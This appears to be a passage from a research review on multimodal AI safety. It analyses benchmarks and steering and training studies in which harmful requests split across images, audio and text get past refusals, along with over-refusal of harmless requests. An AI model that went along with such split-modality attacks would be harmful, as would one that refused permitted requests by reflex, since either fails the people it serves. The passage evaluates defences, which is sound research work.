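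VLSBench has 2,241 image-text pairs. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until the text alone looked harmless, and the benchmark's creators then removed pairs that were safe or mismatched. Among 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a safe reply (a refusal or a warning) 49.8% of the time, GPT-4o 21.4% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 6.6%. Nearly all of Gemini's safe replies were warnings.

A smaller experiment on 200 of the pairs makes the lower scores hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, received only the typed questions and still refused or warned in 20.5% of cases, close to GPT-4o's 21.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B did so in 16.0% of cases with the picture and 29.5% without it. Some of the texts may still hint at the harm, or the models may have declined because the question mentioned a missing picture, which the judge may have counted as a refusal.

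VLSBench also has no harmless image-text pairs, so it can't measure over-refusal. A safety instruction in the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on a subset, but the model may have started warning about everything.

### Missed harm and over-refusal in CSR-Bench

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, February 2026) tests for both kinds of error, using 7,405 items of 61 types in four patterns.

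| Pattern | Types | Items | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27 | 1,087 | Notice a risk that neither the picture nor the text shows alone |
| Over-refusal | 16 | 296 | Answer an alarming message that the picture makes harmless |
| Bias | 12 | 378 | Decline to judge people by their appearance |
| Hallucination | 6 | 5,644 | Rely on the picture when the text is misleading |

In one safety item about industrial work, the user says it is too hot for heavy boots. A typical over-refusal item would pair a question about how to assassinate a target with a screenshot of a video game. Only 15% of the items test harm that arises in combination, so the total number of items overstates the evidence on such harm.

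Such items are rare in existing data. Liu and colleagues searched a dataset of roughly 80,000 samples for unsafe pairs whose picture and text were each harmless and found 40, which supports Hu and colleagues' argument better than the judge experiment does. Because there were so few, Liu and colleagues rewrote harmful texts to sound innocent and generated new scenes. For the items built from existing images, they kept only pairs to which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an unsafe or borderline reply. This makes the test harder, so its scores can't be read as failure rates in ordinary use.

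Human reviewers agreed that 96 of 100 sampled safety items fitted their label, but some of the paper's own examples are weaker. In one, the question is how to obtain a network's password, which is suspicious even without a picture. Another has an apology for not understanding the question in place of the question itself, apparently a chatbot's reply included in the data by mistake.

The table shows results for ten of the 16 models, as scored by GPT-5-nano. Figures are percentages, and higher is better throughout. For the text-only control, Gemini merged each picture and its message into one sentence. The paper gives control results for 13 models.

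| Model | Safety, picture and text | Safety, text only | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3 | 70.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | – | 93.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 62.2 | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 58.9 | 66.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.8 | 63.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9 | 63.2 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.6 | – | 74.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 43.0 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
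| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.9 | 47.8 | 84.1 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2 | 50.0 | 90.0 |

Liu and colleagues see a clear trade-off between missing harm and refusing harmless requests, but the pattern depends on two models. The correlation between the two scores is −0.3 across all 16 models, and +0.3 without the 8B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL that don't reason first. The 8B version has the best safety score and the worst over-refusal of all 16. With reasoning turned on, it misses more harm and refuses far less. Gemini 3 Pro is second on safety and first at answering harmless requests, so a model can do fairly well at both.

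One suggestion is that models earn high safety scores by refusing whenever a sensitive word appears. That could explain the over-refusal, but it does not fit the safety scores well, because the safety texts are supposed to contain no such words. General caution would explain both.

Images can also trigger over-refusal. MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests, includes images with alarming details unrelated to the question, as *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes. In CSR-Bench, the alarming details are in the text. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so a single over-refusal rate may be misleading.

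The text-only control gives the most informative result. Across the 13 models, the average safety score was 51.2% with pictures and 58.0% in text alone, and only one model, MiniCPM, did better with pictures. Pictures therefore made things somewhat worse, but the models still failed 42% of the time with everything written out. Most of the failure rate remains when there is nothing to see. (The controls for over-refusal and bias are less reliable, because the appendix and the main table disagree. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 63.1% of the harmless requests in one and 84.1% in the other.)

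The other two patterns were also difficult. The best model declined only 51.3% of requests to judge people by appearance. Gemini 3 Pro answered 62.4% of ordinary questions about pictures correctly, but only 45.2% when the message included an invented piece of "common knowledge" that pointed to the wrong answer.

### Risk carried by a voice or a background sound

Speech allows a similar test in which the words stay the same. In *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an adult and a child each ask how to use a power drill. The model can give the adult instructions but should tell the child that a grown-up needs to help. In other items, the speaker sounds angry or slurs their words, or a child can be heard in the background. The benchmark covers safety, fairness and privacy in English and Chinese, and 10,124 of its 26,372 items depend on sound in this way.

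Wang and colleagues took unusual care to rule out flawed items. A language model and a human reviewer checked that each transcript was harmless by itself. In the prompt, they reminded every model that the speaker, delivery and background might matter. People who listened to a sample recognised the child's voice in 98.5% of clips and the emotion in 91.2%. Replacing synthetic speech with human recordings changed the average scores by about three points.

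The table shows the percentage of replies that mentioned the cue and then warned or refused. In the last column, text models received the transcript with the cue written out, for example "The speaker is a child".

| Cue | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni with reasoning | GPT-4o-Audio | Cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 39.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Angry speaker | 16.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 88.8 |
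| Slurred speech | 76.1 | 25.9 | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Child in the background | 42.5 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| Unsafe sound in the background | 50.9 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 100.0 |

When the words themselves were harmful, the same models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones. A benchmark that compared speech and text only on such requests would have missed this weakness.

Wang and colleagues call it a speech grounding gap. They report that frontier models can usually identify the cue when asked and can respond to it appropriately in writing, but don't act on it when they only hear it. The written-cue column supports this less strongly than it appears to, because it shows the safest result from three text models, and GPT-4o-Audio might not have responded to the written cue. The scores also exclude cautious replies that never mention the cue, so a low score doesn't mean that every other reply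 was unsafe.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better on a related privacy test. When a user raised a sensitive subject and other people were audible nearby, it warned the user or held back 94.3% of the time. It can evidently detect background voices and act on them, so its 42.5% score with a child in the background may reflect a failure to recognise the voice as a child's or to connect the child's presence with the request.

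Other work is smaller. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) built 70 spoken requests that are safe for adults but risky for children. *ParaBridge* (2026) adapts a speech model to use paralinguistic cues. In its published VoxSafeBench examples, the adapted model refers a child to an adult where the original model gives instructions. These examples were selected, but they suggest that training can at least partly fix the problem.

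### Poor perception or poor judgement

A model that writes the note about the walnut cake may have failed to recognise the walnuts, or it may have recognised them but failed to identify the danger. These failures need different remedies, and the reply alone doesn't show which one occurred.

*MCBench* tries to separate the two. Each of its 1,196 scenes combines a picture, a sound and a written remark, and the model must say whether the scene is safe. The researchers made the safe scenes by changing one or two conditions in the unsafe ones. Guessing scores 50%, and the best model scored 64.5%. The researchers then gave three models the deciding conditions in words, so the models didn't have to perceive anything. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this change. The figures for safe scenes and the averages after the change were calculated from the published results.

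| Model | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3 → 41.4 | 70.7 → 99.8 | 64.4 → 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 72.6 → 26.6 | 56.4 → 98.3 | 64.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.8 → 30.6 | 42.6 → 98.6 | 55.2 → 64.6 |

The models recognised nearly all the unsafe scenes but also called 59% to 73% of the safe ones unsafe, and the smallest model did slightly worse overall. In one safe scene, they concluded from a phone notification that a driver was using the phone. Accuracy should have risen on both kinds of scene if perception had been the only problem. The unsafe scenes alone would have suggested that perception was to blame and that words had fixed it.

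A list of conditions may itself suggest that something is wrong. The same problem affects every test that replaces a picture or sound with words, because whoever writes the description decides what to mention. For example, "a walnut cake" reveals a danger that "a cake on a table" leaves out. The merged sentences in CSR-Bench and the written cues in VoxSafeBench could make the text version easier by doing some of the model's judging for it, and a careless description could make it harder.

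Asking the model directly what it perceives has a similar drawback, because a question about harm prompts the model to look for harm, which an ordinary request doesn't. *Safety for Whom?* asks models what the user intends, who could get hurt and how, and scores these answers separately from refusals. It finds that models often recognise a harm and still help with it. Its requests are written to be harmful, so only some of them depend on the video.

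Even the form of the question can change the result. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), models judged whether a reply suited the speaker's emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 52.1% of the time, which is close to guessing, when it rated each reply alone, and 80.6% when it compared two. A researcher who used only the first method would have concluded that the model couldn't detect the emotion.

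A fairer control would use a full description written by someone who hasn't seen the request and so doesn't know which detail matters. Using this control on matched safe and unsafe scenes, as MSSBench does with pictures, would also show whether the description improved the model's judgement or only made it more cautious.

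## Whether safety learned from text carries over

Suppose a model trained to refuse cake recipes declines a typed request for a lemon cake recipe but answers when the words "lemon cake" appear in a picture. There are at least four possible explanations, and they require different fixes.

A picture may put the model into an internal state that its refusal training, which uses mostly typed examples, never covered. If so, adding pictures to that training should fix the problem.

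The model may instead detect that the request is off limits but produce too weak a signal to trigger a refusal. Its internal state would still differ between requests for cake recipes and requests for bread recipes, and amplifying the signal should restore refusals.

Alternatively, the model may not identify what the user is requesting before it starts to answer. If it first detects only a question about baking something, nothing prompts it to refuse, even if it identifies the item while writing the answer. More refusal training would then mostly make it refuse harmless questions about baking.

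The weakness may also carry over from text. A model that treats speech exactly like text will refuse the same requests in both, but a written story that tricks it into answering a request it should refuse will probably also work when read aloud. The remedy would be to improve the model's refusals in text.

More than one of these can be true of the same model. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the internals of open models and testing different kinds of safety training.

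### Refusal as a direction

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the input so far as a vector of a few thousand numbers. Researchers can calculate the refusal direction, the harmful average minus the harmless one, separately for each layer *l*:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}}$$

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang and colleagues calculate this direction from typed requests and then measure how far along it any other input *x* lies:

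$$p_l(x) = \frac{\left(h_l(x) - \bar{h}_l^{\text{harmless}}\right) \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert^2}$$

The average harmless typed request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, and the harmless average were (1, 1) and the harmful average (5, 1), the direction would be (4, 0). An input at (4, 3) would then score (3 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 16, or 0.75. Wang and colleagues call this score the refusal strength.

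Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and wording, so the direction could reflect those differences. Researchers test this by adding a multiple of the direction to the model's internal state (steering) and counting refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to show that a direction is relevant to refusal, but not that refusals normally work through it. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling a similar experiment on Qwen3-VL a direct causal test of whether the direction governs the model's refusals.

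The more cautious reading seems right here. If steering along a direction raises refusals, then the direction can cause refusals, but the original failure may not have come from a shortage of that signal. Aspirin can likewise cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

### What happens in the middle layers

Wang and colleagues measured refusal strength in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which had refused split requests less often than whole ones. For whole requests, it stayed above 0.9 from layer 16 onwards. For split requests, it rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7.

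They call this "mid-layer dissolution". At layer 12, split requests score almost as high for harm as typed ones, which fits the idea that the model detects the harm and then loses the signal. But if harmless split requests also score high at that layer, the 0.95 is not a sign that the model detected harm.

The refusal directions calculated from split requests were shorter than the one for text, in some cases by about half, and pointed roughly 40 degrees away from it. The study attributes 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to the difference in angle, and concludes that the reduced length is the main cause of the weaker signal.

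Those percentages describe how the forms differ from each other, not how much each factor contributes to the loss. Shrinking the direction by half leaves 50% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, turning it by 40 degrees leaves 77%, and doing both leaves 38%. On a logarithmic scale, the turn accounts for a little over a quarter of that loss, so shrinkage still matters more, but by less than the published split suggests.

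The published numbers contain another clue. Measured along the text direction, the gap between harmful and harmless split requests equals the length ratio times the cosine of the angle. With the published ranges (0.45 to 0.72 for length and 0.73 to 0.86 for the cosine), the gap is somewhere between 0.33 and 0.62. If harmful split requests score about 0.7, harmless ones must score roughly 0.1 to 0.4, whereas harmless typed requests score 0. (This assumes that both measurements come from similar layers.)

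Compared with their typed versions, the harmful requests looked less harmful and the harmless ones looked more harmful. A weaker refusal signal would explain only the first change. Both changes fit the earlier alternative explanation, that the typed questions are very similar for harmful and harmless items.

### Adding the signal back

The study then steered the same model on three kinds of split request, in which the key word was in an image, a recording or a video. One test used the refusal direction from text, and another used a shared direction, the single one that best fits the refusal directions of all the forms. The table gives average percentages over the three kinds of request.

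| Strength of steering | Text direction: harmful refused | Text direction: harmless answered | Shared direction: harmful refused | Shared direction: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 95.2 | 78.9 | 95.2 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 82.2 |
| 0.10 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 99.8 | 46.2 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the shared direction's advantage over the text-only one, but it is substantial only at the highest strength, where either direction makes the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. At the one strength with a good balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the two directions work about equally well. This is good evidence that something learned from text carries over, because the text-only direction was calculated without any pictures or sound but still produces refusals when requests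 contain them. But the comparison has no random direction as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would come from any disturbance of that size.

No fixed strength suits every input, so the study's final method, OmniSteer, uses a small network at each chosen layer to set the strength from the model's current state. The networks were trained on about 5,000 examples of text, speech, text with images and text with video. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2% on average across nine tests on three open models. The table shows the rise for each model, with averages calculated from the published results. OmniBench tests models on ordinary questions about pictures and sound.

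| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | OmniBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4 → 97.0 | 90.1 → 83.9 | 40.4 → 42.5 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 80.3 → 94.3 | 83.0 → 81.8 | 31.2 → 29.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.1 → 82.1 | 84.7 → 83.9 | 39.1 → 37.9 |
| Average | 69.9 → 91.2 | 85.9 → 83.2 | 36.9 → 36.5 |

General ability declined only slightly, but Qwen2.5-Omni's gain came with more refusals of harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 85.7% to 77.2% for typed requests and from 86.0% to 76.0% for spoken ones. Harmless requests with images were unaffected.

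Qwen's refusals rose from just over 50% to almost 100% on Omni-SafetyBench requests that combined text, sound and an image or video. None of the tests used harmless requests in these combined forms or with video alone, so the model may have been refusing nearly all such requests, harmful or not. Its steady OmniBench score makes this unlikely for images with sound. It is harder to rule out for video, because the video training examples all seem to have come from a set of harmful requests.

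MiniCPM-o's results fit less well with a single shared mechanism. Its refusal rate rose only from 25.5% to 40.9% with an image and a recording together, and fell from 58.4% to 54.9% with a video and a recording. A written reminder to behave responsibly, placed around the user's message, produced a higher refusal rate with the image and recording (63.3%). The refusal rate with the reminder averaged 85.2% across all the tests, but the reminder lowered OmniBench accuracy by about 8 points.

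A network that detects harm and then pushes the model towards refusal should increase refusals whatever caused the failure, so even a perfect result would not have confirmed that shrinkage was the cause.

### Evidence from other models

The middle-layer measurements come from one model, and other studies describe somewhat different mechanisms. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of five open models with and without a picture. In every model, adding a picture shifted the state in a consistent direction, which was nearly the same for harmless pictures and pictures from attacks. The direction therefore seemed to depend on the presence of a picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack pictures shifted the state further in that direction than harmless ones did.

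The team then subtracted the average shift for harmless pictures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised refusals of requests with attack pictures from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left them at 15.9%. They repeated the test at three depths in each of the five models, and subtracting the image shift clearly raised refusals more than subtracting the random vector in 13 of the 15 cases.

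This is the best evidence here that a picture can move a model away from the states in which its refusals work. It could also explain why blank images raised success rates on some older models in MMJ-Bench. The size of the effect is much less certain. Yin and colleagues tested only requests that the model had refused without a picture, so the refusal rate for text was 100% by construction. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of the reply, which gave refusal rates of 11% to 32% with a picture. When a language model judged the replies instead, those rates were 81% to 95% even before the shift was removed, and the average gain from removing it fell from 41 points to 8.

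The directions also differed between models. Those in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only pair whose vectors had the same number of dimensions, were nearly perpendicular, and neither direction worked in the other model. If a mechanism does not transfer from one open model to another, there is little reason to assume that it operates in GPT-5 or Gemini, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect.

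#### Speech directions that appear to fail

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for speech that seem to contradict those for Qwen2.5-Omni. Lin and colleagues calculated steering directions from spoken requests and found that adding them made two audio-language models less safe. On FigStep's requests read aloud, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one direction and 90.8% with another. Kimi-Audio's rose from 15.6% to 72.4% and 30.7%, respectively. They conclude that internal states produced by speech are unsuitable for safety steering.

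The first direction is the harmless average minus the harmful average, which is the refusal direction reversed. Adding it should make the model treat a harmful request as harmless and so produce more harmful replies. A simpler explanation of the rise in harmful replies is therefore that the direction worked, and the result may show that speech directions are effective.

The other direction, from harmful requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it refused, points the right way, so its failure is harder to explain. It may be unreliable because it was calculated from only 100 requests, split into two groups that could differ in topic as well as in outcome. Wang and colleagues found that the directions for speech and text were almost parallel in Qwen2.5-Omni, but the two studies used different models, so their results don't have to agree.

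The studies agree that a signal derived from text can help a model refuse harmful spoken requests. SARSteer adds a written refusal to the prompt, records how this changes the model's internal state, and removes the part of the change that resembles ordinary variation among harmless requests. Steering the model with the remaining part reduced the attack success rate on spoken FigStep requests to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% for Kimi-Audio.

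#### Recognition without refusal

A model can also keep its ability to detect harm while losing its tendency to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports this in models trained further on harmless data, and concludes that refusal is a separate component that can be disabled selectively. This makes it more plausible that a model could recognise a harmful picture or recording and still comply. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because extra training, not a change of modality, caused the loss of refusal in these experiments.

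*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that images contribute only weakly to refusals in vision-language models, and adds a training objective to strengthen the images' influence. It studies refusals that a developer can configure, which may not behave like refusals of harmful requests. The plots behind JALMBench's encoder hypothesis and MMJailBench's diagnostics for Gemma 3 show only correlations, so they are weaker evidence than any of the steering experiments.

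Making a model's speech and text representations more alike would not fully solve the problem either. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that close matching can carry weaknesses as well as refusals over from text to speech, although they do not claim that it is the only reason weaknesses carry over.

### Training on text and pictures

Training experiments can test whether examples in one modality improve refusals in another. Early results on vision-language models were encouraging. Wang and colleagues describe VLGuard, which Zong, Bohdal and colleagues released in 2024, as the first public safety dataset for such models. In MMJ-Bench, VLGuard stopped every tested attack on the LLaVA models but was much less effective for Qwen-VL.

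In the same year, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues tested in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* whether safety training needs images. They used textual unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers using only written examples. On the models of the time, this reduced the success of image attacks about as much as unlearning with images did, and needed less computation. However, the leakage that Hu and colleagues criticised when they introduced VLSBench may have made text alone look more sufficient than it was.

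#### Omni-SafetyBench's tests

Pan and colleagues carried out a broader comparison on MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the weaker models in Omni-SafetyBench. They tested three methods that work while the model is replying and need no training:

- ECSO checks the reply with a separate detector. If it finds harm, it replaces the images or sound with captions and asks for a safer answer.
- CoCA compares the model's predictions with and without a safety instruction, and exaggerates the difference.
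- ShiftDC compares the internal states for an image or recording with those for a caption, and uses the difference to correct the reply.

The model was also trained on each of four safety datasets separately. HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain only text, while VLGuard and SPA-VL pair text with images. The table shows conditional attack success rates in per cent, with OmniBench accuracy in the last column. The image input is typographic.

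| Method or dataset | Typed, whole | Phrase in an image | Phrase in a recording | Phrase in both | OmniBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| ECSO | 15.6 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 34.2 | 44.3 |
| CoCA | 7.2 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| ShiftDC | 15.6 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| HH-Harmless | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
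| VLGuard | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 43.7 |
| SPA-VL | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 42.6 |

Safety training on text carries over to audio and images, but less effectively. Training on HH-Harmless reduced harmful replies by 63% for typed requests, 46% when the key phrase was in a recording, and 35% when it was in an image or in both an image and a recording.

Pan and colleagues stress that each dataset helped most in its own modality, and they warn that no dataset will cover every combination of inputs a model accepts. However, VLGuard reduced harmful replies to requests with recordings by 66%, more than either text dataset did, even though it contains no speech. It also matched HH-Harmless on typed requests.

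One possible reason is that VLGuard trains a model to judge a typed question together with content from another channel, which would help with any request split across channels. But the four datasets also differ in their requests and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. A better experiment would train one copy of the model on a set of requests as text and another on the same requests with images.

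ECSO replaces a picture with a caption only when its detector notices a harmful reply. With ECSO, the rate remained at 33.5%, compared with 15.6% for typed requests. If pictures simply bypassed refusals learned from text, captions should have brought the rate close to that for typed requests. Cases the detector missed could explain part of the difference, and the rest may come from splitting the request, which a caption doesn't undo.

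Pan and colleagues conclude that methods that intervene while the model is replying are inherently less effective than training, because they cannot change the model's underlying understanding of safety. They tested only three methods on one model, which is limited evidence for such a general claim. OmniSteer, which also intervenes during the reply but needs some training beforehand, raised MiniCPM-o's refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench from 56.3% to 98.8%.

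#### Converting the training data

One way to fill gaps in coverage is to convert existing training data into the missing forms. Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms each: text, text with an image, text with a recording, and text with both. They trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o on each of the eight datasets and tested each copy on the form it was trained on.

Training on data matched to the test worked only slightly better than training on the original data. The models recovered the smallest share of the possible improvement when the input combined text, an image and a recording. Pan and colleagues suggest that judging such inputs requires harder reasoning, so the same amount of data achieves less. This fits the result of a separate check, in which models trained on the benchmark's own seed requests still had trouble with the combined forms.

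The small gain from adding training examples in the right modality counts against the idea that the original failures came mainly from a lack of such examples, at least for this model and amount of data. But poor conversions could also have limited the gain, for instance if the extracted key phrase did not fit the new typed question. It would be worth training another copy on requests split into two typed parts. If that helped with images and recordings as much as the converted data did, developers could do much of the safety training in text.

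### Training on speech

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) show in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* that safety training can make a model less safe. They trained three generations of Qwen audio models on spoken questions, each paired with a typed instruction to answer the recording. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 questions with safe answers. Another used a different dataset and trained only the first word of the reply, which was "I" for a harmful question (as in "I'm sorry") and a normal opening for a harmless one.

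The paper's own method works on the vector that determines the first word. It estimates which changes to the vector make "I" more likely, then trains the model to make those changes for harmful questions and the opposite changes for harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each of the two newer models and the percentage of harmless questions each refused.

| Model and training | Speech and text | Text only | Speech only | Harmless refused |
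|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.7 | 36.1 | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| First word only | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.0 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| First word only | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

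Ordinary fine-tuning more than tripled Qwen2-Audio's harmful replies to typed requests. The models also refused fewer harmless questions afterwards, so the training seems to have weakened refusal in general, much as training on harmless data did in the other study of audio models. A developer who tested only speech combined with text would have seen Qwen2-Audio improve and missed the damage elsewhere.

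The other two methods improved safety in all three forms, although every training example combined speech with text. Refusals learned from speech can therefore carry over to typed requests, and vice versa. But these results are for plain harmful questions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may still succeed.

They also plotted the oldest model's internal states. Harmful and harmless questions overlapped before training and formed two separate clusters afterwards. The training pushed the two groups apart directly, so the plots show that the method did what it was designed to do, but they are weak evidence that the overlap had caused the earlier failures.

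#### Gains bought with over-refusal

A low attack success rate can be misleading if the model also refuses harmless questions. In one variant, the oldest model, Qwen-Audio, was trained to recover with a refusal after starting a harmful answer. The rate of harmful replies to speech with text fell from 56.7% to 0.3%, but the model then refused 85.5% of harmless questions.

Yang and colleagues' own method increased refusals of harmless questions by only 0.88 points on average, partly because of the training data. GPT-4 had changed a few words in each harmful question to make a harmless counterpart. Replacing these counterparts with unrelated harmless questions raised over-refusal under the first-word method from 7.8% to 18.1% in Qwen-Audio and from 10.1% to 16.6% in Qwen2-Audio.

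They compare methods by subtracting the increase in over-refusal from the reduction in harmful replies. For Qwen2-Audio with speech alone, first-word training reduced harmful replies by 4.9 percentage points and increased over-refusal by 8.8, a net loss of 3.9. This measure treats the two errors as equally bad and assumes that harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the same training would prevent about 5 harmful replies and turn away about 870 harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 5 replies would have been.

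The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests also depends on which requests the test includes. Lin and colleagues paired harmful questions with similar harmless ones, such as how to fake a bank statement and how to obtain an official copy. Before any defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of these harmless questions, compared with 1.3% of those used by Yang and colleagues. The small increase of 0.88 points might therefore have been larger on a harder test. The newer *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests audio-language models on requests that only appear harmful.

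Tests of general ability barely detect over-refusal. A warning prompt developed for vision-language models raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate from 62.0% to 90.0% on harmful requests, and from 21.6% to 63.6% on the harmless requests paired with them. On AirBench, a general audio benchmark, the refusal rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. The stable OmniBench scores in Pan and colleagues' experiments are therefore weak evidence that MiniCPM-o still answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones after training on VLGuard or SPA-VL.

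SARSteer did better on the paired requests. Kimi-Audio originally refused the harmful requests 22.8 points more often than the harmless ones, and steering widened that margin to 77.6 points. Some of the improvement may be specific to the FigStep requests, since Lin and colleagues used 100 pairs from the same collection to set up the method. On pairs based on AdvBench, Kimi-Audio still improved greatly, but Qwen2-Audio's margin barely changed.

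Developers can also add a guard without changing the main model. *OmniGuard* (2025) trains a separate model to screen text, images, video and audio, and reports the best overall results among the guards it compared. Such a guard could make a service equally safe in every modality even if the main model's refusals worked only in text.

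## Tests of deployed systems by developers and outsiders

The steering and training experiments used open models, but most people use models through products such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A benchmark that sends requests through a commercial interface tests the product's filters and other software along with the model.

### What an interface measures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a safety document for ChatGPT's image generator, describes several layers of safeguards. The product can refuse a request before it reaches the generator. A separate safety model then checks all input text and images, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

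For a product that replies in text, the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful reply is roughly

$$(1-b_{\text{in}}) \times c \times (1-b_{\text{out}})$$

where *b*<sub>in</sub> is the share of harmful requests that an input filter blocks, *c* is the share of the rest that the model answers harmfully, and *b*<sub>out</sub> is the share of those answers that an output filter blocks. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests it receives, typed or spoken, and there is no output filter. If the input filter blocks 80% of typed requests and 40% of spoken ones, the benchmark will report 2% for text and 6% for speech. The remedy would be a better filter, since the model treats the two alike.

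A product that accepts speech may transcribe it and pass only the text to the model. Anthropic lists the inputs of Claude Opus 4.7 as images and text "including voice dictation", which suggests this arrangement. Reading harmful requests aloud to such a product would mostly test the transcription. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists only text and images as inputs, so a voice product built on Astra would also need a transcriber.

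Account monitoring can distort a comparison between typed and image requests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests from one account might well be flagged. If the researcher sent all the typed requests first, the model would then be stricter with the image requests, and image inputs would look safer than they are. Sending the two kinds in random order would spread the effect evenly.

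Developers also change products without renaming them. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. An outsider who tests text inputs in March and audio inputs in June may therefore be testing two different versions.

Safeguards in the software around a model can hide differences between models. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but about equal when safeguards were on. These tests measured capability rather than refusal.

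### Typed and spoken requests in the GPT-4o card

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's safety on text and audio inputs. OpenAI used a speech synthesiser to convert its existing text safety tests to audio, then ran transcripts of the model's spoken replies through its standard text classifier. The table shows the share of replies that passed on three of the eight measures.

| Measure | Earlier GPT-4o, typed | New GPT-4o, typed | New GPT-4o, spoken |
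|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe output | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| No unsafe output, non-violent illicit requests | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Harmless request not refused | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The new model did at least as well with speech as with text on all eight measures. This is decent evidence against a collapse in refusals like the one JALMBench later found in LLaMA-Omni, but much weaker evidence against a small gap between speech and text, because the model already passed nearly all of these tests in text. Also, a misheard request would usually count as safe, and a transcript leaves out the tone of the reply.

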